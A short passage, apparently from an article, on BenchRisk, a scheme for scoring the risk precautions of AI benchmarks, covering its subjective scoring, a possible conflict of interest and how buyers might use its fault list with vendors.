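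The scores are fairly subjective, since experts chose the severities and the value of each precaution. When five of the researchers independently scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. AILuminate, which had the highest average score, also shares at least one author with BenchRisk.

BenchRisk doesn't require benchmark makers to prove they have taken a precaution. McGregor and colleagues note that makers can also undo a precaution later, for instance by sharing the data with a paying partner. The list of faults is therefore probably more useful to a buyer than the totals. The buyer could go through the list with the vendor, ask for evidence on each point, and require a yearly statement naming everyone who has received the data.
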